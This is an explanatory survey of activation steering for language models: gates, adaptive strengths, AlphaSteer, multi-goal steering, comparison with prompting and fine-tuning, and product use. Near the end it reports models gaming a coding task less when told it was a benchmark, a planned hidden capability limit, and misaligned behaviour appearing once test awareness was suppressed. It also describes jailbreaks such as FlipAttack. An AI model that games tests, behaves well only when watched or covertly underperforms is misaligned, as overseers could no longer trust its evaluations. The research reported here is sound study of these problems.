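The gate g is 0 or 1, α is the strength and v is the direction. Ordinary steering sets g to 1 and keeps α and v constant. *FineSteer* (2026) describes steering methods similarly, as functions that turn a request's activation into a steering vector. Other methods constrain the added term to be near zero on ordinary inputs.

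### Switching steering on with a gate

Token entropy can tell a search program when to consult a value model. A gate for steering usually reads the activations instead. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced an early version named CAST. It uses a behaviour vector v, which produces refusals, for example, and a condition vector c, which represents a type of request:

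steered activation = h + α · v if sim(h, proj_c h) > θ, and h otherwise

Here proj_c h is the part of h along c, sim is cosine similarity and θ is a threshold. For h = (3, 4) and c = (1, 0), the part along c is (3, 0) and its similarity to h is 0.6, so a threshold of 0.5 turns steering on. The activation (−3, 4) also scores 0.6, because the sign of the part along c doesn't affect the result. Once the condition holds, the program adds the behaviour vector in all later forward passes.

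To build a condition vector for harmful requests, Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and paired them with ordinary instructions. They then used a grid search to choose the layer, the similarity threshold and whether the condition is met above or below that threshold. Most of their experiments take less than an hour to reproduce. An operator can join several conditions with "or", but this raises the false alarm rate. Ten conditions that each wrongly flag 1% of requests would together wrongly flag 9.6% if their errors were independent.

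*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested CAST on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, CAST only slightly reduced the share of safe but dangerous-sounding questions that the model answered, from 92.4% to 90.0%. But accuracy on two sets of maths problems fell to zero on all three models. Llama refused most maths problems because their scores were on the harmful side of the threshold.

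Sheng and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and more careful calibration, such as adding maths problems to the ordinary examples, might have avoided this failure. Still, a gate that separates harmful prompts from general instructions can fail badly on text that resembles neither.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose that 1% of 100,000 requests need steering, and that a gate catches 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It steers 900 requests correctly and 4,950 needlessly, and misses 100. Only 15% of the steered requests needed it. The same gate does much better where more requests need help:

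| Requests that need steering | Steered correctly | Steered needlessly | Steered requests that needed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 50% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 95% |

Whether 4,950 needless interventions matter depends on how much harm each one does. If steering fixes 60% of the requests that need it and spoils 10% of those that don't, the gate in the first row fixes 540 answers and spoils 495. Steering everything would fix 600 and spoil 9,900, so even this gate is far better than none. Cutting needless interventions to 900 would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.9%.

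A test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts hides the problem. An operator needs to know the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, and measuring a rate below 1% with any precision takes thousands of such requests.

### Predicting which problems a model will fail

Gates are better suited to hard tasks, where the model fails often. Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons*, use one in AdaRAS, a method for improving answers to maths and programming problems. It steers individual neurons, the single numbers computed inside each layer:

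1. Sample several solutions to the same problems and pair correct solutions with incorrect ones.
2. For each neuron, subtract its average activation in the incorrect solutions from its average in the correct ones. The difference is S.
3. Keep only neurons whose average has a different sign in the two groups, and choose the 50 with the largest differences, about 0.03% of all neurons.
4. Before the model answers a new problem, a small classifier predicts from the prompt's activations whether it will fail.
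5. If the classifier predicts failure, add α · S to each chosen neuron at every decoding step.

A neuron that averages 0.3 in correct solutions and −0.2 in incorrect ones passes the sign test, with S = 0.5. A neuron that averages 0.9 and 0.3 has a larger difference, 0.6, but does not pass because both averages are positive.

The failure predictor reached an AUROC of 0.83 on AIME problems, meaning that it assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen failure than to a randomly chosen success 83% of the time. The false-alarm rate depends on the threshold. If the scores of both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, catching 90% of failures would require flagging about 46% of successes. Under the same assumptions, the gate in the base-rate example would need an AUROC of about 0.98.

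The next table converts the accuracies for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 into numbers of problems solved.

| Test | Problems | Unsteered | Steered without the gate | Full AdaRAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23 | 11 | 13 | 14 |
| AIME 2025 | 22 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| AIME-Extend | 150 | 71 | – | 79 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1,165 | – | 1,175 |

The reported gains of more than 13 percentage points on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 amount to three problems on each test, and the gate accounts for one or two of those three. With the gate added, a different steering method solved two more problems on AIME 2024 and two fewer on AIME 2025. These tests are too small to show how much the gate helps.

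The gains also depend on the prompt and on how the program chooses tokens. Without the phrase "Let's think step by step", the steered and unsteered models each solved 11 of the problems from 2025. AdaRAS raised a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model's scores by 9 and 14 points on the two tests when the program always chose the most probable token. With Qwen's recommended random sampling, the average gain over four runs was only about 1 point on each test, less than the variation between runs.

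AdaRAS requires training a gate but not the guided model, although Dong and colleagues describe the method as requiring no additional training. Training the AIME gate took 18 minutes and used 828 problems labelled by whether the model had solved them. The gate adds about 0.09 seconds per problem, which is very little compared with the time taken to generate a long solution.

### Computing the strength

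A program can also steer every input but adjust the strength. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) computes the strength from the current activation with a learned sensing vector c:

steered activation = h + (c · [h, 1]) d

The vector d is the steering direction, and [h, 1] is the activation with a 1 added at the end. The steering strength is the dot product of [h, 1] and the sensing vector c. With c = (0.5, −1, 0.2), the activation (2, 0.3) gets a strength of 1.0 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9, while (0, 0.3) gets −0.1. If every entry of c except the last is zero, the method becomes ordinary steering with a fixed strength. Each layer has its own sensing vector, which must be trained.

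*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) avoids this training by choosing where the activation should end up instead of how far it should move. For a direction u of length 1 and an average activation ā from the desired examples, the strength is

α(h) = u · (ā − h)

If u = (1, 0) and ā = (3, 2), the rule moves each activation along u until its component in that direction matches ā's, which is 3. The activation (1, 0.5) therefore moves by 2 and (2.5, 4) by 0.5. Applying the rule twice has the same effect as applying it once. The fixed endpoint prevents a large overshoot, but an activation that starts at 4 moves back to 3, which weakens the behaviour. The activation for an unrelated request also ends at 3, so the method doesn't replace a gate.

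*RAPTOR* (2026) sets the strength so that a probe becomes almost certain that the concept is present, with a probability of at least 0.9999. For a linear probe with score z, this requires z ≥ 9.21, so the strength is

α(h) = (9.21 − z) / (w · v)

where w is the probe's weight vector and v is the steering vector. An input with a score of −9.21 therefore needs twice the strength of one with a score of zero. In the experiments, between 54% and 83% of the combinations of layer and prompt needed steering. The median strength was between 3.6 and 12.4, but the largest was 249. The probe nearly always reached its target, which does not show that the model's answers were coherent or expressed the concept. A limit on the strength would be a sensible precaution.

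### Changing the direction

A rule that assigns a direction to every possible activation is a vector field:

steered activation = h + α · v(h)

One way to build such a field is to train a nonlinear classifier with a score s(h) and set v(h) to the gradient of s, the direction in which the score rises fastest. For example, if an activation has two numbers and s is their product, the gradient is (3, 1) at (1, 3) and (−1, 3) at (3, −1). K-Steering, a 2025 method, follows a classifier's gradient. Li, Li and Huang proposed a context-dependent method called steering vector fields in 2026.

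Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, obtain a varying direction without a classifier. Their method maps activations into a space where curved patterns become straighter, adds a fixed step there and maps the result back. It uses kernel principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation after comparing activations through a polynomial, (x · y + γ)^p, where p is 2 or 3. If φ is the mapping and z is the difference between the two groups' average positions in the new space, scaled to length 1, then

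steered activation = φ⁻¹(φ(h) + α · z) + h − φ⁻¹(φ(h))

The last two terms restore the part of h that the mapping loses. Suppose, for example, that an activation is a single positive number and φ squares it. Adding 3 in the new space moves an activation of 1 to 2, but moves an activation of 6 only to about 6.24. With many dimensions, both the direction and the distance of the move depend on the starting activation.

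Raval and colleagues compared this method with steering along the difference of means on Phi-3.5-mini and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The table shows the largest increase in each behaviour, in percentage points for multiple-choice questions and in points out of 100 for traits in free text.

| Behaviour | Llama, linear | Llama, Curveball | Phi, linear | Phi, Curveball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
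| Self-awareness (choice) | 14 | 24 | 0.6 | 25.4 |
| Wealth-seeking (choice) | 15 | 28 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| Power-seeking (choice) | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Corrigibility (choice) | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |
| Humour (text) | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |
| Rudeness (text) | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61 | 100 |
| Excitement (text) | 41.4 | 37.9 | 90 | 90 |
| Sadness (text) | 15.4 | 19.5 | 85 | 100 |

Curveball did better than linear steering in seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons but in only three of the eight free-text ones. On Llama, its average gain in free text was 28 points, against 49 for linear steering. The paper's claim that Curveball "consistently outperforms" linear steering is therefore too strong.

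It may be possible to tell in advance when the curved method, Curveball, is worth using. Raval and colleagues measured whether it moved activations further when they were further from their matching positive examples. The correlation was 0.38 to 0.54 for the three multiple-choice behaviours where Curveball did better on Llama, and −0.42 for corrigibility, where it did worse. For the free-text traits, the correlation was close to zero. They proposed this check after seeing the results, so it still needs testing on new behaviours.

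Curveball also needs much more data. Existing datasets had 200 to 300 examples per behaviour, so the researchers generated 8,000 to 10,000 conversations for each. They acknowledge that the mappings may slow the generation of every token. Comparing one activation of 2,048 numbers with 8,000 stored ones takes about 33 million arithmetic operations, roughly 1% of a forward pass of the small Llama, and the method makes this comparison more than once per token.

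### Leaving ordinary inputs unchanged

AlphaSteer replaces the fixed vector with a matrix Δ:

steered activation = h + λ · Δh

The matrix should turn the activations of ordinary prompts into zero and those of harmful prompts into a refusal direction r. Fitting it takes three steps:

1. Collect activations from ordinary prompts and find the directions in which they barely vary from zero. These form the approximate null space.
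2. Build a matrix P that keeps only the part of an activation in the null space.
3. Set Δ = MP and fit M by regularised linear regression so that MPh is close to r for harmful prompts.

For example, suppose ordinary activations lie along the first of two axes, so P keeps only the second number. If a typical harmful activation is (1, 2) and the refusal vector r is (−1, 1), the matrix can turn any activation into its second number times (−0.5, 0.5). The harmful activation then receives the full refusal vector, and an ordinary activation at (3, 0) receives nothing. A new ordinary prompt with activation (3, 0.2) receives a small push of (−0.1, 0.1).

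In practice, ordinary activations are exactly zero in few directions, so Sheng and colleagues treat the 60% of directions in which they are smallest as the null space. As a result, the intervention still has a small effect on ordinary prompts.

The method was tested against seven kinds of jailbreak, none of which appeared in the training data. The first figure in each cell below is the percentage of jailbreak prompts the model refused, and the second is its average score on four tests of ordinary usefulness.

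| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 48.0 / 67.1 | 20.6 / 77.6 | 24.7 / 63.8 |
| Fixed refusal vector | 100 / 29.1 | 100 / 19.7 | 99.4 / 2.4 |
| CAST | 80.6 / 30.2 | 67.3 / 30.1 | 73.0 / 25.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 91.9 / 67.3 | 97.3 / 75.9 | 98.2 / 62.4 |

This is the clearest gain from adapting the intervention among the systems discussed here. It doesn't seem to require training on every type of ordinary prompt. When Sheng and colleagues removed all maths from the training data, accuracy on GSM8K stayed at 84% for Llama and fell from 95% to 91% for Qwen.

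The strength still matters. Against one version of FlipAttack, a jailbreak that reverses characters or words, Llama refused 2% of prompts at a strength of 0.4, 49% at 0.45 and 99% at 0.5. An operator who lowers the strength slightly could therefore lose most of the protection against some attacks. The best strength for Gemma was only 0.14.

Fitting took 90 seconds on about 14,900 ordinary and 2,000 harmful prompts, while training the model to refuse took 20 minutes on the same amount of data. Each steered layer needs an extra matrix multiplication. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, this adds about 34 million operations per token, or 0.2% of a forward pass, and the matrix takes up 32 MiB per layer at two bytes per number.

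#### Minimal change on average

Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, build on an earlier method that moves activations as little as possible on average while removing a concept. It looks for a matrix A and a vector b that

minimise the average of ‖Ah + b − h‖², subject to Cov(Ah + b, Z) = 0

where Z records whether the concept is present. Zero covariance means that a linear predictor can't recover the concept from the steered activation. For activations with zero mean and equal, uncorrelated variation in every direction, and a concept direction s of length 1, the solution is h − (h · s)s. With s = (1, 0), the activation (3, 1) moves by 3 and (0.1, 1) by only 0.1. MidSteer extends this approach to replacing one concept with another.

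An intervention that makes a small change on average can still make a large change for some requests, or in the model's behaviour. A developer can merge a map that adapts the intervention to each input into the weights of some layers, where it adds no computation when the model runs. Serving two customers with different settings then requires two copies of the edited weights.

### Steering towards several goals at once

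Adding two vectors at the same layer can weaken both if they partly oppose each other. For example, the sum of v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (−0.6, 0.8) is (0.4, 0.8), which has a component of only 0.4 along each original direction. Averaging the two vectors instead reduces that component to 0.2. Averaging four perpendicular vectors leaves each with only a quarter of its strength, even though they do not interfere with each other.

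Applying each vector at a different layer can reduce interference, but then someone has to choose the layers. Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues (2026), in *SYNC*, let the program choose them again at every token:

1. While the model reads the prompt, add the average of all persona vectors at every layer. A persona is a trait such as power-seeking or sycophancy.
2. During generation, measure the cosine similarity between each layer's activation and each persona vector, averaged over the last 32 tokens.
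3. Subtract the long-run average for that layer and persona, then subtract the other personas' average score at the same layer.
4. Give each persona the free layer where its remaining score is highest, and add its vector there.

If two personas have scores of 0.05 and −0.01 at a layer after the first subtraction in step 3, their final scores are 0.06 and −0.06, so the layer suits the first persona better.

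The experiments covered seven personas, two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and two ways of building the vectors, or 28 combinations. SYNC had the highest steerability in 21 of them, and its lead over both other methods was statistically significant in 15. For sycophancy, another method had higher steerability in all four combinations. Most effects were small. The median slope was about 0.18 points per unit of strength on a five-point scale, or about half a point over the whole range from −1.5 to 1.5.

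Choosing layers at every token probably doesn't explain the gain. When Wicaksana and colleagues kept the layers fixed during generation but still steered the prompt, most of the improvement remained. Choosing layers dynamically added a statistically significant gain in steerability in only one of the combinations they tested. The comparison with averaging also used the same strengths for both methods, which favours SYNC because averaging weakens each vector.

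SYNC removes the search for layers but still needs some tuning. The researchers tried three rates at which prompt steering fades towards the end of the prompt, and chose the best for each model, group of personas and type of vector. Steering the prompt also prevents requests with different persona settings from sharing a cached prompt.

Other methods for steering toward several goals at once need more training. *ORBIT* (2026) reports that MAT-STEER learns a gate for each token, K-Steering trains a classifier for a fixed set of behaviours, and Compositional Steering Tokens require training for each combination. Ten behaviours form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more, so training for each combination soon becomes impractical.

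### Does flexibility reduce reliability?

Some failures follow from a method's design, and more data can't remove them. A fixed vector changes the activations of ordinary requests even if its examples represent the behaviour well. If a gate gives harmful and ordinary requests overlapping scores, moving the threshold only exchanges missed cases for false alarms. AlphaSteer can't act on a harmful request whose activation has no component in the null space, because Δh is then zero for every M. Two vectors that point in partly opposite directions weaken each other when a program adds both at the same layer.

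Better data or calibration can fix other failures, probably including CAST's refusal of maths problems. They can also correct a poor choice of layer. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) finds that the best layer depends strongly on the concept, so testing every concept at the same layer can make steering look unreliable even when another layer would work well. To find promising layers, the paper compares 500 activation differences per concept and looks for layers where they point in similar directions.

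A more flexible rule can be less reliable. When Sheng and colleagues replaced AlphaSteer's linear map with a small neural network, Llama refused 93.4% of jailbreaks, up from 91.9%. But it answered only 63.6% of safe questions that sound dangerous, down from 91.2%. The researchers suspect that the network overfit, learning details of its training examples that did not apply to new prompts.

The repairs also bring back some of the preparation that guidance was meant to avoid:

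| Method | Data beyond the steering vector | Preparation | Added work while running |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAST | 8,100 prompts | Search for layer and threshold | Similarity check |
| AdaRAS gate | 828 labelled problems for AIME | 18 minutes of training | About 0.09 seconds per problem |
| Curveball | 8,000–10,000 conversations, also used for the direction | Fitting the curved space | Several mappings per token |
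| AlphaSteer | About 16,900 prompts | 90 seconds of fitting | One matrix multiplication per steered layer and token |
| SYNC | None | Search for the fading rate | Similarity checks at every layer and token |

Most of these amounts are modest, and an operator can reuse a gate for harmful requests with several behaviour vectors. Validation may take more work than fitting. If an operator offers five vectors, four strengths and three gate thresholds, customers can choose among 60 settings. The operator needs 300 tests of a setting without a failure to confirm, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than about 1% of the time. Testing all 60 settings therefore takes 18,000 answers for each model.

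An operator can therefore offer both flexibility and reliability by limiting customers to tested settings. Testing five settings takes only 1,500 answers, and customers can still switch between them immediately. Letting each customer set any strength or combine any vectors offers more freedom, but nobody can test every setting in advance.

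## Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

An operator who needs only a few tested settings could write a prompt for each one or fine-tune a copy of the model. Guiding the model during generation is worth the extra work only if it works better than these alternatives or neither is available. For simple requests, such as mentioning a topic, a prompt has usually worked better than a steering vector, although methods from 2026 have narrowed the gap.

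### Prompting as guidance

A prompt can describe the desired behaviour, show examples of it, or do both. URIAL, a method in Pan and colleagues' survey, uses one system prompt and three examples to make an untuned model behave like an assistant. Prompting also works on closed models.

The operator pays for the prompt on every request. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* listed prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, a 1,000-token instruction adds 0.8 cents to each request before any discount, and a 500-token answer costs 2 cents.

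Prefix caching avoids most of the repeated computation. With a 1,000-token instruction and a 100-token question, the model processes only 100 tokens in prefill instead of 1,100. The instruction must come first and stay identical, so a date or customer name at the top of the prompt can make the rest of the cache useless. Caching also doesn't shorten the text the model attends to while it writes. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the cached instruction takes up 125 MiB, and the model reads it again for every new token.

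Small additions to a prompt can change behaviour a lot. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models on a programming task where they could cheat. When the prompt included an added line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The line changed the information in the prompt, not just the wording. The result is tentative because peralice did the work in a couple of days and chose the line that had seemed most telling in earlier tests.

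A prompt that suits one model may not suit its successor. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi passes on advice that prompts for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* also covers instructions written for earlier models. Still, an old prompt runs on a new model, whereas an operator has to rebuild a steering vector for it.

### AxBench

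In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering to prompting and fine-tuning. They tested two layers in each of the instruction-trained Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each of the four combinations of model and layer, they drew 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from an existing list. The task was to make the model include a given concept in its answers to unrelated instructions.

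The training data for each concept consisted of 72 answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote to include it and 72 ordinary answers. At less than $0.00006 per example, this cost under one cent per concept. The test then went as follows:

1. Take ten instructions from AlpacaEval and generate answers of up to 128 tokens. For steering methods, repeat this at 14 strengths.
2. Have a judge model give each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency.
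3. Combine the three scores with the harmonic mean, 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c), or give zero if any score is zero.
4. Choose the best strength for each concept on five instructions and report the score on the other five.

A fluent, relevant answer scores 0 if it omits the concept and 1.5 if it includes the concept only partly. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction for each concept, and this instruction went before the request.

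| Method | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | Average of all settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.165 |
| Probe | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.098 |

(The prompting scores differ between layers of the same model only because each layer has its own list of concepts. Full fine-tuning covers 20 concepts on the smaller model.)

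Prompting beat every steering method in all four settings. The larger model followed prompts much better than the smaller one, but was hardly easier to steer. The best steering method was Wu and colleagues' own ReFT-r1, which learns a single direction by training it both to detect the concept and to make the example answers more likely. The boundary between steering and fine-tuning is not sharp, since they count LoReFT as fine-tuning even though it also edits activations and leaves the weights unchanged.

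AxBench also measured how well each method detects a concept in a text. Probes had an average AUROC of 0.940, about the same as difference of means at 0.942, but were far worse at steering. This is strong evidence that a direction useful for detecting a concept may be poor for producing it.

AxBench's comparison favours prompting because instruction-trained models have learned to follow prompts. Operators still benefit from this advantage in practice, since most available models have had this training. A more serious limit is that AxBench tests whether a model can mention a concept on request, which provides little evidence about behaviours that a prompt can't easily describe or that a model might resist.

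### Sparse autoencoders and a reply to AxBench

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of many learned directions, called features, only a few of which are active at once. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give its two steps, which for an activation h are

features z = σ(h · W_enc + b_enc)

reconstruction ĥ = z · W_dec + b_dec

The function σ sets every feature below a learned threshold to zero. Training needs no labels and minimises the squared difference between h and ĥ plus a penalty for each active feature. The autoencoders that Jørgensen and Hansen used have about 131,000 features, of which around ten are active for a typical token.

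Each row of W_dec is a direction d that a program can use for steering. One method sets a feature to a chosen value α, reconstructs the activation and adds back the part that the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. All the other terms cancel, which leaves

steered activation = h + (α − z) d

where z is now the feature's original value. With α = 100, an activation where the feature is at 0 moves by 100 times d, and one where it is already at 40 moves by 60 times d.

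An autoencoder's features come without names, so a language model usually labels each one after reading texts on which it is active. Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that poor labels had hurt the autoencoders' results in AxBench, so they instead took labels from the tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts. Their program measures how often each feature is active in each post and matches features to tags. It drops tags with fewer than 50 posts and features that barely affect the output, then keeps the 50 best matches in each forum.

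With these labels, steering the 9-billion-parameter Gemma scored about as well as the LoRA baseline for several forums. But LoRA's score came from the original AxBench concepts, and the prompting score also rose with the new labels. Simple tags such as "baseball" are probably easier to work with, and LoRA might also have scored higher with them. Jørgensen and Hansen also say they depart from AxBench by tuning the steering strength separately for each feature, although Wu and colleagues describe doing the same for each concept.

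Prompting still performed better, so the paper's subtitle, that sparse autoencoders "can outperform simple baselines", is too broad. The better results also required supervision in the form of tagged posts, and the researchers tuned the matching settings by hand. Testing 50 matches with 20 instructions at 20 strengths takes 20,000 answers per forum. An operator with that much labelled data could also build an ordinary steering vector or fine-tune the model. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and see more use for it in research than in production.

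### Training a steering method to imitate a prompt

A prompt also works by changing activations, since later tokens attend to it. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured this change by running a model twice over the same answer, once with an instruction in the prompt and once without, and subtracting the activations. The difference was large at some tokens and almost zero at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector adds the same amount at every token.

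Their replacement for the prompt computes a strength for each token:

steered activation = h + α · max(0, w · h + b) · v

If w · h + b is 1.5 at one token and −0.4 at the next, the program adds 1.5αv to the first token's activation and leaves the second unchanged. Training adjusts w, b and v so that the steered activations match the prompted ones as closely as possible. The researchers could apply the method at one layer or at all of them. In some tests they trained only on answers in which the prompt had worked, so the steered model could do better than the prompted one.

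The table shows AxBench scores for layer 20 concepts, with all four steering methods trained to match the prompted activations.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Fixed strength, one layer | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| Strength set per token, one layer | 0.367 | 0.900 |
| Fixed strength, all layers | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Strength set per token, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |

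The best version beat prompting on both models, but most of the improvement seems to come from learning to imitate the prompt and from steering every layer. With a fixed strength at all layers, the method beat prompting on the smaller model and nearly matched it on the larger one. Setting the strength for each token added less than 0.1. On the smaller model, the full method also made answers noticeably less relevant to the request. It was also trained on answers written by GPT-4o-mini, which the prompting baseline didn't have.

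Prompting worked better than steering for exact formatting. The next table gives the percentage of formatting instructions that four models followed. The steering method was applied at a single layer and trained to make the example answers more likely.

| Method | Phi-3-mini | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| Prompt | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
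| Both | 89.8 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 93.1 |

Steering all layers helped, but still fell short of prompting on three of the four models. Some of the instructions include a number, such as how many sections to write, and a single learned direction can't take that number as input. Combining steering with prompting gave by far the best results, though it lowered coherence by 2 to 6 points out of 100 on three models and by almost nothing on the fourth.

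Training a replacement to imitate a prompt saves the prompt's tokens, but this saving may be small with prefix caching. A better reason to use the method is that the strength α can still be adjusted. However, the operator first needs a prompt that works and then has to train the replacement.

### A small test against safety tuning

The evidence on steering and fine-tuning is more limited for safety. Pan and colleagues compared one method from each stage of their survey on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, using 456 plain harmful requests, 500 adversarial ones designed to get around refusals, and 753 harmless questions.

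| Method | Plain harmful requests blocked | Adversarial requests blocked | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 37.6% | 5.1% |
| SafeDecoding (fine-tuned) | 100% | 94.6% | 54.4% |
| URIAL (prompting) | 99.3% | 66.6% | 15.9% |
| SCANS (steering) | 99.3% | 97.8% | 0.8% |
| RA-LLM (checks the request) | 100% | 98.0% | 36.1% |

SCANS uses the model's activations on each request to decide whether to steer the model towards refusal or away from it. It blocked 16 more adversarial requests than SafeDecoding and refused about 6 harmless questions, compared with about 410 for SafeDecoding. It also refused fewer harmless questions than the original model.

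This is an impressive result for steering, but a weak test of fine-tuning. SafeDecoding trains a safer copy of the model and mixes the copy's predictions with the original's for the first few tokens, so it is closer to using a guide model than to ordinary fine-tuning. The refusal count relies on keywords, so it can include cautious answers that aren't refusals. All the results come from one model, released in 2023, that had already had safety training. A newer model might refuse more of the adversarial requests before any intervention, leaving less for steering to improve.

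### When fine-tuning pays for itself

If fine-tuning and guidance work equally well, the choice depends largely on the number of requests. Fine-tuning becomes cheaper once this number exceeds

(cost of tuning − cost of setting up the guidance) / extra cost per guided request

Suppose tuning costs $500, an ordinary answer costs $0.001 and guidance costs nothing to set up. Best-of-8 generates seven more answers per request, which adds $0.007, ignoring the cost of scoring them. Tuning then pays for itself after about 71,000 requests, or a little over two months at 1,000 requests a day.

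The same calculation gives very different results for other methods. The estimates below use the slowdowns reported earlier and assume cost is proportional to time.

| Guidance | Extra cost per request | Requests before tuning is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | $0.007 | 71,000 |
| Two 7B guide models for a 70B model | $0.0005 | 1 million |
| Steering vector at one layer | $0.00004 | 12 million |

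At 1,000 requests a day, a steering vector would stay cheaper than fine-tuning for about 33 years, so its running cost is rarely a reason to prefer fine-tuning, although its unreliability might be. The guide models would look worse if the table included the price of the extra memory they need.

Setup costs can also change the break-even point. If an operator spends $200 on labels to calibrate Best-of-8, the break-even point falls to about 43,000 requests. Changing requirements make tuning more expensive, because every new version needs its own tuning run. An operator who changes the behaviour each month needs more than 71,000 requests a month for tuning to be cheaper, and ten customers with different requirements each need that many.

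This calculation leaves out testing, which both approaches need. It also leaves out delay, and a user may be unwilling to wait for eight answers even if the operator can afford them.

### Distilling guidance into the weights

An operator can use guidance first and fine-tuning later. Distillation trains a model to give the guided answers without the guidance:

1. Collect typical prompts and generate answers with guidance.
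2. Remove the answers that fail a check by people or a stronger model.
3. Fine-tune the model on the remaining prompts and answers.
4. Serve the tuned model on its own.

With the prices above, generating 10,000 training answers with Best-of-8 costs $80. If this is in addition to the $500 for tuning, the break-even point rises from 71,000 to about 83,000 requests. After tuning, each answer takes the same computation as an unguided one. The check in step 2 can be slow and expensive because it runs only once.

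With fine-tuning, the operator can't change the strength of the guidance without training again, and offering five strengths means training five versions. LoRA preserves some flexibility because the server can load a different set of added weights for each customer. Any faults in the guidance also end up in the training data. If a reward model overrates long answers, the tuned model will learn to write long answers, and switching off the reward model no longer helps. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's earlier safety training, a risk that Heyman and Vandeputte mention.

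The fine-tuning results in AxBench are a small example of distillation, since Gemma learned from answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote when instructed to include a given concept. On the 9-billion-parameter model, both tuned versions scored well below prompting Gemma directly, with only 72 training examples per concept. More data might close that gap, but it would also take more compute.

### How developers use steering

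Anthropic's public documents from 2026 clearly show prompts being used in products, while steering appears mostly in research and testing. For example, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that safety instructions in the system prompt improved how the model handled harmful requests on the company's website.

Anthropic briefly announced steering as a safeguard in a public product. The first version of the Claude Fable 5 system card, which Willison (2026) quotes, described limits on requests for help developing frontier language models. The company planned to make the model less effective at these tasks, without telling the user, through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors or fine-tuning a small set of weights.

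This plan lasted less than 48 hours. After strong criticism, Anthropic replaced the hidden intervention with a visible switch to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to thezvi. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 dates the revision to June 11, two days after publication. The episode points to a drawback of steering in a product. Users can't see steering in the conversation and may mistake a deliberate limit for an ordinary error. The complaints were about secrecy, so they aren't evidence that steering failed technically.

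#### Testing models that recognise tests

Steering has a clearer advantage over prompting when a model might not follow an instruction honestly. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* gives the example of a deceptive model. Asking such a model to be honest might do nothing, whereas steering changes its activations directly.

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. Telling it that the situation is real is unlikely to help, since a tester could write that too. Researchers therefore look for a direction that represents awareness of being tested, subtract it from the model's activations and run the test again. If behaviour gets worse, the original result may have depended on that awareness.

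In 2025, Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its awareness of being tested, using both sparse autoencoder features and vectors from contrasting prompts (Hua, *Tim Hua's Shortform*). *Balancing Rigor and Utility* reports that the model showed misaligned behaviour in 0% of cases without steering and in 8% with this awareness suppressed. The rate in real use could differ from both figures. Steering vectors with harmless purposes can also make models less safe, so part of the increase might be a side effect of steering itself. Comparing the result with vectors unrelated to testing, at strengths that disturb the model equally, would help to separate this side effect from the effect of suppressing awareness.

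The method was still in use in 2026. According to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic looked for signs of test awareness that Claude Mythos Preview hadn't put into words, and studied what happened when Anthropic suppressed them.

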